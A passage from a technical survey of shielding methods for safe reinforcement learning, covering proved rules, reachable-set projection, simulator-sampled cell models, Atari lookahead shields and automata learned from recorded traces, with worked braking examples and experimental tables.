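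In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) built shields from proofs of this kind. An engineer first proves the model safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks every step. A tool, ModelPlex, then converts the controller into a formula that is true or false for a given current state and proposed action. The agent chooses only among actions for which the formula is true. Fulton and Platzer proved that an agent restricted this way stays safe throughout training if the equations describe the environment accurately.

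This guarantee has no time limit, and it covers every position and speed without dividing them into cells. A, b and e are symbols in the proof, so the same proof applies to every car and the engineer only has to fill in their values.

### What the proof takes on trust

The engineer can make a mistake when filling in the numbers. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs about 14.0 m to stop. A shield with b set to 5 would still let it accelerate with 11.4 m left, and the car would then hit the wall at about 4.6 m/s with its brakes fully on. The engineer should therefore use the weakest braking the car might have, on a wet road with worn tyres and a full load, together with the strongest acceleration and the longest delay.

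The equations can also have the wrong form. The model above has no term for gravity along the road, so the proof is correct only for flat roads. A downhill slope of 10 per cent reduces the car's braking deceleration by almost 1 m/s² and increases its acceleration under engine power by the same amount. The car then needs about 14.2 m to stop, even if its brakes are as good as the engineer believed.

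Third, Fulton and Platzer assume that the agent observes the entire state directly. If the speedometer shows 10 m/s when the car is doing 10.5, the true requirement is 12.5 m. An engineer who knows the largest possible error can add it to each reading before applying the rule. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says a major drawback of formally constrained learning is that the methods work only on handcrafted symbolic states, so someone has to supply quantities like "distance to the wall" as numbers.

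### Cruise control with a proved rule

Fulton and Platzer tested their method on simulated cruise control, in which a car must follow another without hitting it or losing it. The state had two dimensions, the gap between the cars and their relative speed. The agent could brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed, and it learned by Q-learning, a simple method that stores an estimated value for each action in each state. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from all 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable:

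| Outcome | With shield | Without shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Kept a steady distance | 473 | 72 |

The shield prevented every crash, but the shielded car nearly always lost the car in front. (According to the paper's text, it fell behind less often than the unshielded car, but this contradicts the paper's table.) The proved rule always permits widening the gap, and the shield does nothing to discourage it. The unshielded agent also learned poorly, still crashing from four in five starting states after 100,000 steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a shield speeds up learning.

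Fulton and Platzer then deliberately violated the model by adding a 5 per cent chance that the gap would suddenly shrink by 2 units. The shielded agent crashed from 5 starting states, and the unshielded one from 10,561. When they raised the chance to 50 per cent, the shielded agent crashed from 41. The shielded agent's crashes were few, but the theorem no longer rules them out. In this version, the agent could also take any action whenever a runtime monitor detected that the last movement contradicted the equations.

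### Several candidate models

Cautious parameters can restrict the agent more than safety requires. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² but the shield's model uses 4 m/s², the car has to stop accelerating 2.6 m earlier than necessary. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) reduces this excess restriction by giving the shield several candidate models, each with its own equations and its own proved rule. The agent may take an action only if it is safe under every remaining candidate. After each step, the shield discards the candidates that could not have produced the observed movement.

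Suppose the candidates are braking rates of 4, 5 and 6 m/s². At first the car needs 14.0 m, because the weakest candidate might be the true one. The first time it brakes, its speed falls by 0.5 m/s in 0.1 seconds. Only the middle candidate fits this, so the car then needs only 11.4 m. The agent has to brake to find this out, and one version of the algorithm favours actions that help distinguish the candidates.

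Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe if one of the candidate models is accurate. They also prove that the wrong candidates are eliminated with probability approaching 1 if every state has a safe action that would rule them out. In their main experiment, again on simulated cruise control, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and could change from one training episode to the next. Over 1,000 episodes, the new method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than the 2018 method.

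Fulton and Platzer wrote a library of updates that change the equations, the controller's test and the proof together, so the engineer does not have to prove every candidate model safe from scratch. One update adds a disturbance to the equations and enlarges the safety margin to match, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

Requiring one candidate to be accurate is still demanding. If the true braking rate is 4.5, all three candidates above are wrong, and the first hard braking eliminates them. The algorithm as published then allows every action, because an action only has to be safe under the remaining candidates, and none remain. The grid-world shield in the previous section fails in the same way when the opponent leaves its circuit. A noisy speed reading could also eliminate the accurate candidate, unless that candidate's equations allow for noise. If rain later makes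 a discarded candidate accurate, the algorithm does not bring it back right away. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set only at fixed points, such as when a car has cleared an intersection and approaches a pedestrian crossing.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* uses a continuous range of parameter values, which avoids the gaps between separate candidates. In one of its examples, a train commanded to accelerate at rate u actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown in advance. The shield relies only on the braking that the current bounds on θ and φ guarantee. If the driver can command braking of 5 m/s², and the bounds are at least 0.85 for θ and at most 0.25 for φ, the guaranteed braking is 0.85 × 5 − 0.25 = 4.0 m/s². Measurements of the real acceleration then tighten the bounds. With θ at least 0.98 and φ at most 0.05, the guaranteed braking rises to 4.85 m/s².

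Because the measurements are noisy, each tightening of the bounds has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a limit on the total chance of error, for example one in a million, and once that limit is reached, the bounds stay as they are. The agent may choose which measurements to combine, but only before seeing their values, because otherwise it could pick the most favorable ones. This guarantees that the system stays safe with probability at least 1 minus the limit.

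In four simulated case studies, agents with this shield never crashed, while unshielded agents crashed an average of 94 to 987 times during training, depending on the task. On tracks with unknown, irregular slopes, a train earned an average return of 9.1 with tightening bounds, 5.8 with fixed bounds, and 10.0 with no shield.

### Reachable sets computed on the move

A proved rule requires someone to find an invariant, which is hard for a car steering between other cars. The alternative is to compute where the car could go. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) does this for all possible actions at once.

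The car and the wall show the idea. The car is doing 10 m/s and the wall is 10 m away. The agent can choose an acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s², which the shield writes as −1.5 + 3.5α with α between −1 and 1. A disturbance can add up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction, written as 0.2β with β between −1 and 1. After one second, the car's position is

9.25 + 1.75α + 0.1β.

This expression gives the reachable set and shows which part of it each action leads to. The agent controls α but not β, so the shield must assume β = 1. The position then stays below 10 only if α is less than about 0.37, which means an acceleration below −0.2 m/s². If the agent proposes +1, the shield substitutes the closest safe action, a value just under −0.2. Kochdumper and colleagues call this action projection.

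A set of this form, a centre plus several directions each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1, is called a zonotope. Real vehicles need more complicated sets, because the effect of steering depends on speed and heading. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore use polynomial zonotopes, in which the factors can also be raised to powers and multiplied together, so the set can be curved. Nobody can compute the exact reachable set for nonlinear equations in general. Their algorithm replaces the equations with a polynomial and adds an error term large enough to cover the difference, so the computed set always contains the exact one.

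In the example, the car ends its one safe second just short of the wall and still doing almost 10 m/s, too fast to stop in time. The calculation guarantees safety only up to its time horizon. The proved rule has no such limit because it includes the braking distance. Kochdumper and colleagues name two remedies. The shield can accept only plans that end in a safe stop, or a separate fail-safe planner can take over when the shield finds no safe plan.

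They tested the shield on four systems:

| System | State dimensions | Action dimensions | Horizon | Average time to solve for the safe action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real model race car | 5 | 2 | 2 s | 0.14 s |
| Car in simulated traffic | 4 | 2 | 0.8 s | 0.043 s |
| Simulated quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 2 | 0.5 s | 0.004 s |
| Simulated quadrotor in three dimensions | 10 | 3 | 3 s | not given |

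These times exclude most of the work on the reachable sets, which Kochdumper and colleagues computed in advance.

The race car is the only physical test of the four. It was 51 centimetres long, drove at up to 0.5 m/s, located obstacles with a laser scanner and ran the shield on its own processor. The agent had trained without a shield on four similar maps. On the real course, it drove into an obstacle without the shield, but with the shield it went around the obstacle and reached the goal. This shows that the method can run on a small computer in a real car, but one low-speed course is little evidence of reliability. The calculation delay also matters more at higher speeds. In 0.14 seconds, the race car covers at most 7 centimetres, while a car at 10 m/s covers 1.4 metres. The shield can allow for this by predicting where the car might be when the calculation ends and planning from there.

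Kochdumper and colleagues found the disturbance ranges for the race car by recording its movements and choosing ranges wide enough for the model to reproduce them. For acceleration, the largest disturbance was only 0.007 m/s². The recordings cover only this car on this floor at these speeds. On a wet floor, the ranges might be too narrow, which would make the reachable sets too small.

The larger traffic experiment used 2,000 recorded or constructed scenarios. The unshielded agent had 10 collisions and the shielded agent had none. The shielded agent also reached its goal in slightly more scenarios, 1,925 against 1,907. To predict the other cars, the shield computed every position they could reach while obeying traffic rules, so the guarantee doesn't cover drivers who break those rules. The 0.8-second horizon is also shorter than the 2 seconds a car needs to stop from 10 m/s at 5 m/s². The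 absence of collisions beyond that horizon is an experimental result rather than part of the guarantee.

Only the agent for the quadrotor in a vertical plane trained with the shield. It had to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden area, and it never entered that area during or after training. It finished learning after about 400,000 steps, while an agent that received penalties for violations needed 2 million and was still committing them at the end. In the three-dimensional test, a quadrotor flew through 100 tunnels full of random boxes, and the shield corrected its action in 5,078 of 5,760 steps (88%).

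### Dividing the space into cells

Engineers can also use reachable sets to build a finite model before training and then solve a safety game like the water tank's. They divide the states into cells, for example all states with a distance between 11 and 12 m and a speed between 9 and 10 m/s. For each cell and each action, they compute a set that contains every state the car could reach from anywhere in the cell within one decision period. Every cell that this set touches becomes a possible next state. The resulting transition graph is conservative, because wherever the car is in its cell, its true next state lies in one of the listed cells. (The calculation also has to cover the movement during the period, or a fast car could jump over a thin obstacle.)

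A sound division can still be useless. If the car in the cell above brakes at 5 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, its speed falls to between 8.5 and 9.5 m/s and its distance to between about 10.0 and 11.1 m. These ranges overlap the cell with a distance of 10 to 11 m and the same speed range as before, 9 to 10 m/s. In the game, the environment can choose that cell, then the one at 9 to 10 m with the same speed range, and so on up to the wall. The model therefore allows the car to brake continuously without its speed leaving that range, so the shield would forbid driving at 9 m/s at any distance from the wall.

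Smaller cells solve the problem. Braking always moves the car to a lower speed cell if each cell is no wider than the speed the brakes are certain to remove in one period, here 0.5 m/s. The distance cells must also be small, because the game can lose up to one cell's width to rounding at every step. Stopping from 10 m/s takes 20 steps, so 1 m cells could lose up to 20 m, and 1 cm cells up to 20 cm. With 1 cm cells, 50 m of road takes 5,000 distance cells and 21 speed cells (one of them for standing still), or 105,000 combinations. That is manageable, but adding the car's sideways position and heading, with 100 cells each, brings the total to about a billion.

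Kochdumper and colleagues also divide the state space, but only to save time. They compute reachable sets for large cells in advance and extract the part they need during operation. A car moves the same way regardless of its position and heading, so they keep the number of cells down by not dividing those dimensions. The race car required 5 such sets and the planar quadrotor 256. This shortcut is less useful in a safety game, because the wall is in a fixed place and so position matters. Engineers who have a simulator but no equations can fill in the cells by sampling, though this weakens the guarantee somewhat.

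### Labor

The equations are often the easy part. The race car's model has five lines, most of which come from a standard textbook description of a car. Someone then has to measure the constants and find ranges for the disturbances. For the planar quadrotor, the constants include its mass, its moment of inertia and the distance from its motors to its centre. Measuring replaces some of the guesswork in hand-written transitions, but the engineer still has to think of including the slope.

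The proof can be short. Fulton and Platzer's whole proof script for a simple braking car has three commands, and a person supplies the invariant in the second. According to *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, a computer can in principle settle every proof obligation if the unknowns are plain numbers and the equations of motion have polynomial solutions. Otherwise an expert may have to guide the prover, and realistic models usually require insights specific to the application. For a train on a track of unknown slope, for instance, the designers had to work out how quickly a slope estimate goes out of date as the train moves. Once the proof exists, running the shield adds little computation, at most 15 per cent of the training time in the paper's experiments.

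Reachable sets require less ingenuity but more computing. The engineer supplies the equations and ranges, chooses a horizon and decides how often to replan. The running time of Kochdumper and colleagues' reachability algorithm grows with the fifth power of the number of state dimensions, so doubling the race car's 5 dimensions to 10 would multiply the running time by up to 32. The same change would make a safety game with 100 cells per dimension ten billion times larger.

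## Models computed from a simulator

Many agents train in a simulator, a program that computes how the environment responds to each action. Shield designers need to know which states can follow a given state and action, and they can find out by running the simulator. They then don't have to write out transitions or find an invariant, and the simulator can contain collisions, switches and lookup tables that a theorem prover could not handle. But the assurance is weaker, because each run shows what happens from only one of infinitely many states.

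### Three kinds of access

An engineer who can read the simulator's source code or its full internal state can sometimes translate it into a complete model. Pranger and Könighofer's export command does this for their grid games, which have few states and simple rules. But reading the state is of little use if the engineer can't interpret it. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, worked with an emulator, a program that imitates an old games console. The console has only 128 bytes of memory, but they still found it difficult to tell from those bytes whether a player had broken even a simple rule, so they used the screen image, the score and the number of lives instead.

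Even when the simulator's workings are hidden, an engineer may be able to set it to a chosen state, try an action, then go back and try another. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) distinguishes random access, which allows any state, from local access, which allows only states the simulator has already visited. Local access is easy to provide, since the engineer only has to save the simulator's state and reload it. Random access is often impractical in large environments, where nobody knows which states are possible. For example, setting every joint of a simulated robot independently may well put its hand inside its chest.

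Some simulators, like real machines, only run forward from a fixed starting point, so nobody can undo a fatal action. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume this kind of access in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, so they have to keep the agent safe even while it collects the data for estimating transition probabilities. Both methods below need a simulator that can be reset.

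### Cells filled by simulation

The previous section divided continuous states into cells and used reachable sets to list the cells that could come next. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) gets this list from simulation. Its main example is a bouncing ball, described by its height and velocity. Every 0.1 seconds the agent chooses whether to hit the ball, which works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each bounce removes a random 3 to 15 per cent of the ball's speed. The ball must never come to rest, but each hit is penalised, so the agent should hit as rarely as it can.

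The method has five steps:

1. Divide the heights and velocities into cells, for example 0.01 m by 0.01 m/s.
2. Place evenly spaced sample points in each cell. Four per dimension make 16 points.
3. For each action, run the simulator from every point for one decision period and note the cell where it ends.
4. List all the noted cells as possible next states for that cell and action.
5. Solve the safety game on the resulting transition graph.

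To handle random effects, the engineer can treat the random number as one more dimension to sample, or use its worst value if that is known. For the ball, the worst value is the one that makes it lose the most speed when it bounces.

Brorholt and colleagues also shielded a car that follows another car, a converter that must keep its output within half a volt of 15 volts, and an oil pump that must keep a tank between two limits. To test each shield, they had an agent choose actions at random under it for a million episodes:

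| Task | Cells | Points per dimension | Computing time | Unsafe episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouncing ball | 3.6 million | 4 | 19 min | 0 |
| Cruise control | 1.5 million | 4 | 36 min | 0 |
| Voltage converter | 7.0 million | 4 | 1 h 19 min | 0 |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | 4 | 5 h 23 min | 0 |

For the ball, they also computed a shield with JuliaReach, a program that calculates conservative reachable sets. That shield is safe by construction, but it took 41 hours to compute. The two shields agreed almost everywhere, though the JuliaReach shield was slightly more conservative.

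### Why samples are not a proof

Suppose a robot hops forward and stays in the air for 0.3 seconds. One cell contains all take-offs from a position between 0 and 1 cm at a speed between 100 and 110 cm/s. With two sample points per dimension, the simulator runs only from the cell's four corners, and the robot lands at 30 cm and just short of 31, 33 and 34 cm. The model therefore lists only the landing cells 30–31, 32–33 and 33–34. The shield permits the hop even if the floor has a slot between 31 and 32 cm, although a robot that takes off from 0.5 cm at 103 cm/s would land in the slot, at 31.4 cm.

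Three points per dimension would have found this slot, because a take-off from 0 cm at 105 cm/s lands at 31.5 cm. But in general, no fixed number of points is certain to find every transition. A sampled model contains only transitions that happened in the simulator, so it may not be conservative, and the shield may be unsafe.

This happened with the ball when Brorholt and colleagues used cells of 0.02 and two sample points per dimension. They found an unsafe run with that setup, but none with four points. They think moderate sampling works well in practice partly because the shield still blocks an action if the samples miss one dangerous cell but reach another.

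They make a statistical claim instead of giving a proof. If a shield failed in 0.0005 per cent of episodes, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of completing a million episodes without a failure. They therefore report, with 99 per cent confidence, that the shields for the car, the converter and the pump are safe in at least 99.9995 per cent of episodes. For the ball they report 99.9999 per cent, but that would take about five million episodes, and they describe only one million. A ball episode lasts two minutes, so at a failure rate of 0.0005 per cent the ball would be dropped about once in nine months of continuous play.

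The result also depends on which agent is playing. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random agent because a trained one might have learned to avoid danger and so would rarely test the shield. But a random agent keeps the ball moving fast by hitting it often. An agent trained to use few hits would let the ball slow down until the shield intervened, so it might spend more time in states where a missing transition matters.

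For the converter, sampling two points per dimension on the coarsest grid produced a shield that passed the million-episode test. Sampling three or four points revealed further transitions that left the game with no winning strategy from the starting state. The shield therefore existed only because its model lacked those transitions. They may have been harmless side effects of the large cells, but the test cannot show whether they were.

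Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) automated the method in *Uppaal Coshy*. Their tool computed a ball shield with 1.43 million cells in 218 seconds. It still spaces its starting points evenly, but it samples random effects, up to 20 times per point in their experiments, which they acknowledge can miss rare cases. They ran each of four shields 10,000 times and saw no unsafe runs, which supports a safety rate of at least 99.47 per cent.

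### Keeping the number of cells down

Four variables with 100 divisions each make 100⁴ = 10⁸ cells. With three sample points per dimension, each cell has 3⁴ = 81 points, so with two actions the simulator has to run 1.6 × 10¹⁰ times. Computing the ball shield in the table took about 115 million runs and 19 minutes, or roughly 100,000 runs per second. At that rate, the four-variable shield would take about 45 hours. With a detailed physics simulator that needs a millisecond per run, the shield would take half a year on one processor. Each additional variable multiplies the number of runs by 300.

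Larger cells save time, but they can leave the game without a winning strategy. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, avoid this by choosing different variables. A ball in flight constantly changes its height and velocity, so it crosses many cells. As with the braking car in the previous section, the rounding losses add up, until the model allows the ball to stop when a real ball would keep bouncing. The ball's energy stays constant in flight, however. For a ball of 1 kg at height p with velocity v, it is

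E = 9.81p + v²/2.

If one side of each cell measures energy, the ball stays in the same energy band until it bounces or the agent hits it. The shield also depends on whether the ball is above 4 metres, so the other side measures velocity, which together with energy determines height. Energy and height leave open whether the ball is rising or falling, and solving the game with those two marked every cell unsafe.

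| Task | New variables | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | Angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Angle and adjusted angular velocity | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

The 19 minutes match the 2023 grid of 3.6 million cells, so the time saved on a grid of 520,000 cells would be smaller than the table suggests.

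For the satellite and the ball, Brorholt and colleagues used their knowledge of physics to choose the variables. For the pole, they solved the game for just three steps on a coarse grid, which gave them the rough shape of the boundary between safe and unsafe states. They then fitted a curve to that shape and measured angular velocity relative to the curve. This required no physical insight, but someone had to look at the boundary, and they have not yet turned the method into a general procedure.

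### Looking a few steps ahead

New variables are unlikely to make the method work for a walking robot. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 36 variables. Splitting the range of each variable into just two parts would produce about 69 billion cells. An alternative is to simulate only what could happen next from the current state.

Giacobbe and Kroening's shield for Atari games uses the game emulator as its model. Before each action, the shield saves the emulator's state and runs the game forward, at first with the actions the agent would choose. If nothing unsafe happens within H steps, it allows the agent's action. Otherwise it reloads the saved state and tries other sequences. It allows an action if at least one safe sequence of H steps begins with it, and among the allowed actions it picks the one the agent ranks highest. The console has 18 possible actions,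 so with H = 5 there can be 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, sequences. Usually the shield needs to try very few of them, because most states have a safe continuation that is easy to find.

"Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience" defines 43 safety rules for about 30 games, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault. It tests each rule by running seven trained agents from 30 different starting states. Without a shield, the agent kept the rule in all 30 runs for only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and rule, and 24 of the rules were broken by all seven agents.

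They added a shield with H = 5 to two of the agents, one trained with the DQN algorithm and the other with IQN. Both agents then obeyed all the rules that Giacobbe and Kroening call shallow, meaning a player can always avoid a violation by acting differently within the last 10 frames. The gun rule is shallow because the player can stop firing just before the gun overheats. But the DQN agent still broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, and the IQN agent broke 21, the same as without the shield. Giacobbe and Kroening report how much computation the shield needs only in relative terms, and it grows exponentially with H.

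One of the rules for Bowling forbids missing all the pins. The player throws the ball hundreds of video frames before it misses, so by the time a five-step lookahead shows the miss, it is too late to change the throw.

As with the reachable sets in the previous section, the shield's lookahead has to cover the car's whole stopping time. If a car is heading for a wall at 10 m/s and needs 2 seconds to stop, a shield that looks only 1 second ahead will not force it to brake until the wall is about 7.5 metres away, and the car will hit the wall at about 5 m/s. A lookahead of 2 seconds would be enough, but with a choice of three actions every 0.1 seconds, there are up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, action sequences to check.

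When Giacobbe and Kroening's shield finds no safe sequence, it uses the agent's own choice rather than a fixed fallback such as braking. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) looks ahead in a learned model instead and adds learned estimates of harm beyond the horizon.

The cell method has no horizon, because the solver works backwards through the game until it finds no more dangerous states. The resulting shield can block an action whose harm is hundreds of steps away, but the method only works for systems with a handful of variables. Lookahead can handle a simulator with thousands of variables, but it checks only a few steps ahead. It also needs the simulator while the agent is operating, so the simulator has to run faster than the real environment.

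### The gap between simulator and reality

Giacobbe and Kroening's agents played inside the same emulator that the shield used for its predictions, so every prediction was correct. No simulator reproduces a real machine exactly. A shield that is exact for its simulator still has all of the simulator's errors, and more cells or a longer lookahead will not remove them. If the simulated brakes act at once and the real ones take 0.2 seconds, a car at 10 m/s travels 2 metres further than the shield predicts.

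A shield can fail because of timing alone, even when its equations are exact. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) tested this in simulation with a car and a deliberately unsafe controller. The ordinary filter (a filter, like a shield, corrects unsafe actions) used a grid of 5.1 million points. It could act only at fixed intervals, so it intervened too late, and only 5 to 11 of 100 runs were safe. Enlarging the unsafe region to allow for one interval raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 89.

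Brorholt and colleagues tested their sampled shields only in simulation, so hardware results come from related filters. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), researchers moved a shield from simulation to a real household robot without retraining it or verifying it again. The robot had no collisions in 18 indoor episodes with the shield on, but collided in 27.8 per cent of episodes with it off. It reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of episodes either way, less often than in simulation. The shield's input was a laser scan of the robot's immediate surroundings, which is probably easier to simulate than friction or contact. The sample is also small, since a robot that collides in 15 per cent of episodes has about a one in twenty chance of completing 18 without a collision.

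*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports ten hardware trials per method with a delivery robot. The safety filter was trained only on synthetic warehouse data. The filtered robot never collided, although its computed safety value sometimes fell slightly below zero, meaning it had entered the region computed as unsafe. A safety margin around the obstacles prevented collisions in those cases. Without a filter, the best planner succeeded in seven of ten trials.

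The gap between simulation and hardware was clearer on other robots. In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026), the least restrictive filter that kept a humanoid safe in simulation allowed small violations on the real robot, mainly during fast movements. The paper lists delays, noisy measurements and inaccurate friction and mass values as the main differences from simulation. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter that held the robot at a safety limit on hardware but not in simulation. Estimated positions and a human operator's varying movements may have brought the robot close to limits that it never approached in simulation. A million simulated episodes would reveal little about such states if the simulator never produces them.

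A simulator can also be wrong about whether an accident happened. *VLPSA* (2026) tests a filter for robot arms in the physics simulator MuJoCo, which detects contact using simplified shapes. A check against the detailed shapes showed that 89 per cent of the collisions recorded without the filter were real, but only 41 per cent of those recorded with it. Counting every recorded collision would therefore have understated the filter's benefit.

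Engineers can allow for some of this error by running the simulator with several values for each uncertain quantity, such as friction or mass, and accepting an action only if it is safe in every run. Trying three values for each of four quantities takes 81 times as many runs. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025), which uses a physics simulator to check a robot's planned movements, varied only two parameters and says that a real application would probably have to monitor more of what can go wrong. It also warns against relying too heavily on nominal values being close to the true ones. Varying a parameter doesn't help with an effect that the simulator leaves out.

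### Labor

If a good simulator already exists, little modelling work is needed. In earlier studies of the cruise control task, researchers carefully designed a safe strategy by hand, whereas Brorholt and colleagues ran their program directly on the task. With the 2025 tool, the user requests a shield in a single query that names the safety rule, the relevant variables, their ranges and the number of cells. The model can call C code, so an engineer can reuse parts of an existing simulator. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation* points out that operators of robots in space, mines and nuclear plants often already have simulators for training staff and testing changes, and can use them for safety checks at little extra cost.

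Some choices still need an expert. The tool sets every variable that the user leaves out to its initial value, so leaving out one that affects safety can make the shield unsafe. If a simulation leaves the chosen ranges, the tool reports an error by default, but the user can tell it to treat everything outside them as safe or as unsafe. Treating it as safe removes all protection there. The other option makes the shield stricter, so in the ball example it forbids hits that would push the ball's speed above the chosen range.

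Writing the safety rules can take longer than obtaining the model. Giacobbe and Kroening based some rules directly on the game's life counter or score. Other rules required programs that tracked coloured pixels on the screen, and these took by far the most work and were the most prone to mistakes. A robot with a camera has the same problem, and its images are messier than a game screen.

Lookahead computes during operation instead of building a model beforehand. *Shield-Loco* (2026) uses a physics simulator to protect a real Unitree Go2 robot from collisions. It plans five footsteps ahead, about 150 simulation steps, and revises its plan three times a second on a powerful graphics card. At that rate, a person who steps in front of the robot just after a revision may go unnoticed for a third of a second.

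If no simulator exists, someone has to write the equations of motion, measure the constants and compare the result with the real machine, which is most of the work described in the previous section. For a car on a straight road, there is then little reason to sample the simulator, because the same equations can be used in a proof. Sampling is more useful for machines with many impacts and switches, such as a robot that walks or handles objects. But simulators also tend to model contact badly, so these machines need the most calibration.

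## Automata learned from recorded traces

An operator who has neither equations nor a simulator may still have traces recorded during earlier runs. Automata learning algorithms can turn these traces into an automaton that serves as the shield's abstract model, so nobody has to work out the environment's rules first. But the automaton can only reflect what happened during the recording, which may not include accidents, the events that matter most to a shield.

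### From traces to an automaton

Suppose a small heater has two actions, heat and cool, and burns out if it heats twice in a row. Nobody has written this rule down, but there are three traces (an illustrative example):

1. heat (fine), heat (burnt out)
2. cool (fine), heat (fine)
3. heat (fine), cool (fine)

The learning algorithm first arranges the traces in a prefix tree, in which traces share a path until they differ. The first and third traces, for example, share only the step "heat". Each node stands for one history, so this tree has six nodes: the start, "heat", "cool", "heat, heat", "heat, cool" and "cool, heat". The tree is already an automaton, but it makes no predictions about histories outside the traces, such as "cool, heat, heat".

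To generalise, the algorithm merges nodes that behave alike. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, used a variant of the RPNI algorithm (short for regular positive and negative inference). RPNI goes through the nodes from the shortest history to the longest and merges each with an earlier one unless the recorded outcomes contradict each other:

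- "Cool" merges with the start, because heating is fine after both. Each action must lead to a single next state, so "cool, heat" now also merges with "heat".
- "Heat" can't merge with the start, because another heat burns the heater out after "heat" but not at the start. It becomes a state of its own.
- "Heat, cool" merges with the start, because no trace continues after it and so nothing contradicts the merge. The same goes for "heat, heat", though by then the heater is broken.

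Two states remain, which a person might call cold and warm:

| State | Heat | Cool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cold (start) | Fine, becomes warm | Fine, stays cold |
| Warm | Burns out | Fine, becomes cold |

This automaton is correct, and it predicts that "cool, heat, heat" burns the heater out, even though no trace contains that sequence. A shield computed from it blocks heating in the warm state. The heater reports "fine" in both states, so a model with one state per observation would have merged them.

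Merging can also produce a wrong model. Suppose the heater is still hot when the recording starts, so the first "heat" action burns it out, and the only traces are "heat (burnt out)" and "cool (fine)". No trace continues after "cool", so RPNI merges the state after "cool" with the start state, and the automaton predicts that heating always burns the heater out. The shield then blocks heating permanently, and the agent can never record the trace that would correct the mistake.

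### A shield rebuilt during training

Waga and colleagues run the learning algorithm alongside the agent. As the agent explores, the program records every action and outcome. At regular intervals, it uses RPNI to learn a new automaton from all the recorded data, then solves the safety game on that automaton to get a new shield. The agent then continues exploring under this shield.

The method assumes a deterministic system, in which the agent's action and the environment's action together determine the outcome, so any randomness must be visible as an action of the environment. In the paper's version of the water tank, the program records the inflow and outflow at every step. A real tank would need flow meters on both pipes.

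To avoid mistakes like the one with the hot heater, Waga and colleagues merge two nodes only if the traces from both share a sequence of actions and outcomes longer than a minimum length. Nothing follows "cool" in that example, so the node stays separate. The minimum is at most 5 and falls as the agent survives longer, which makes merging easier. If episodes can last 100 steps but end after 20 on average, the minimum is (100 − 20)/20 = 4. If they last 90 on average, it is about 0.1.

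Waga and colleagues also changed how the shield treats actions that appear in no trace. The usual computation would block such an action, because the automaton has no transition that keeps the agent safe after it. This would stop the agent from exploring, so they add an extra state that counts as safe and send every unrecorded transition there. An action stays blocked if even one recorded reply from the environment leads to a violation. In their definition, the extra state has no exit, so once the agent has done something new, the shield permits everything, presumably until the next episode. The hand-written grid-world shield did the same after an observation that contradicted its model, but this happens much more often with a learned model, because almost everything is new early in training.

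Theorem 13 of the paper guarantees that if the learned automaton is an abstraction of the real system, an agent that takes only actions permitted by the shield satisfies the safety specification, whatever the environment does. The automaton is an abstraction if, for every sequence of agent and environment actions possible in the real system, it has a matching run with the same output.

RPNI is certain to learn such an automaton once the data include a characteristic set, which is roughly enough traces to reach every state, try every transition and distinguish any two states. The shield can prevent the data from ever including this set because it blocks some actions. Waga and colleagues argue that the data eventually include the part of the set that concerns permitted actions, provided the agent keeps trying all of those actions and episodes are long enough to reach every state. The agent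 is then safe in the limit, but the argument doesn't bound how long this takes. No one can tell from the traces alone whether the set is complete. For example, the three traces that were enough for the heater would look the same if the heater also burned out on its hundredth use.

Waga and colleagues tested their shield on seven simulated tasks, including the water tank, a taxi on a small grid and a racing car. They compared it with unshielded learning and with safe padding, an earlier method that also learns a model from data but uses each observation as a state, without merging any. They trained 30 agents for each task and method. In all seven tasks, agents trained with the learned shield had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour on average. For the racing car, they had about 77 per cent fewer than with unshielded learning and 70 per cent fewer than with safe padding.

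The improvement was much smaller on a 5-by-5 grid with a second, randomly moving robot. The average number of episodes with a collision fell by 20 per cent, from 6,996 without a shield to 5,623 with one. Training lasted 100,000 steps, so the shielded agent still hit a wall or the other robot about once every 18 steps.

The shield also affected how well the finished agents performed. In four tasks, every method produced agents that were safe in all test episodes. The other three tasks gave mixed results:

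| Task | Measure | No shield | Safe padding | Learned shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
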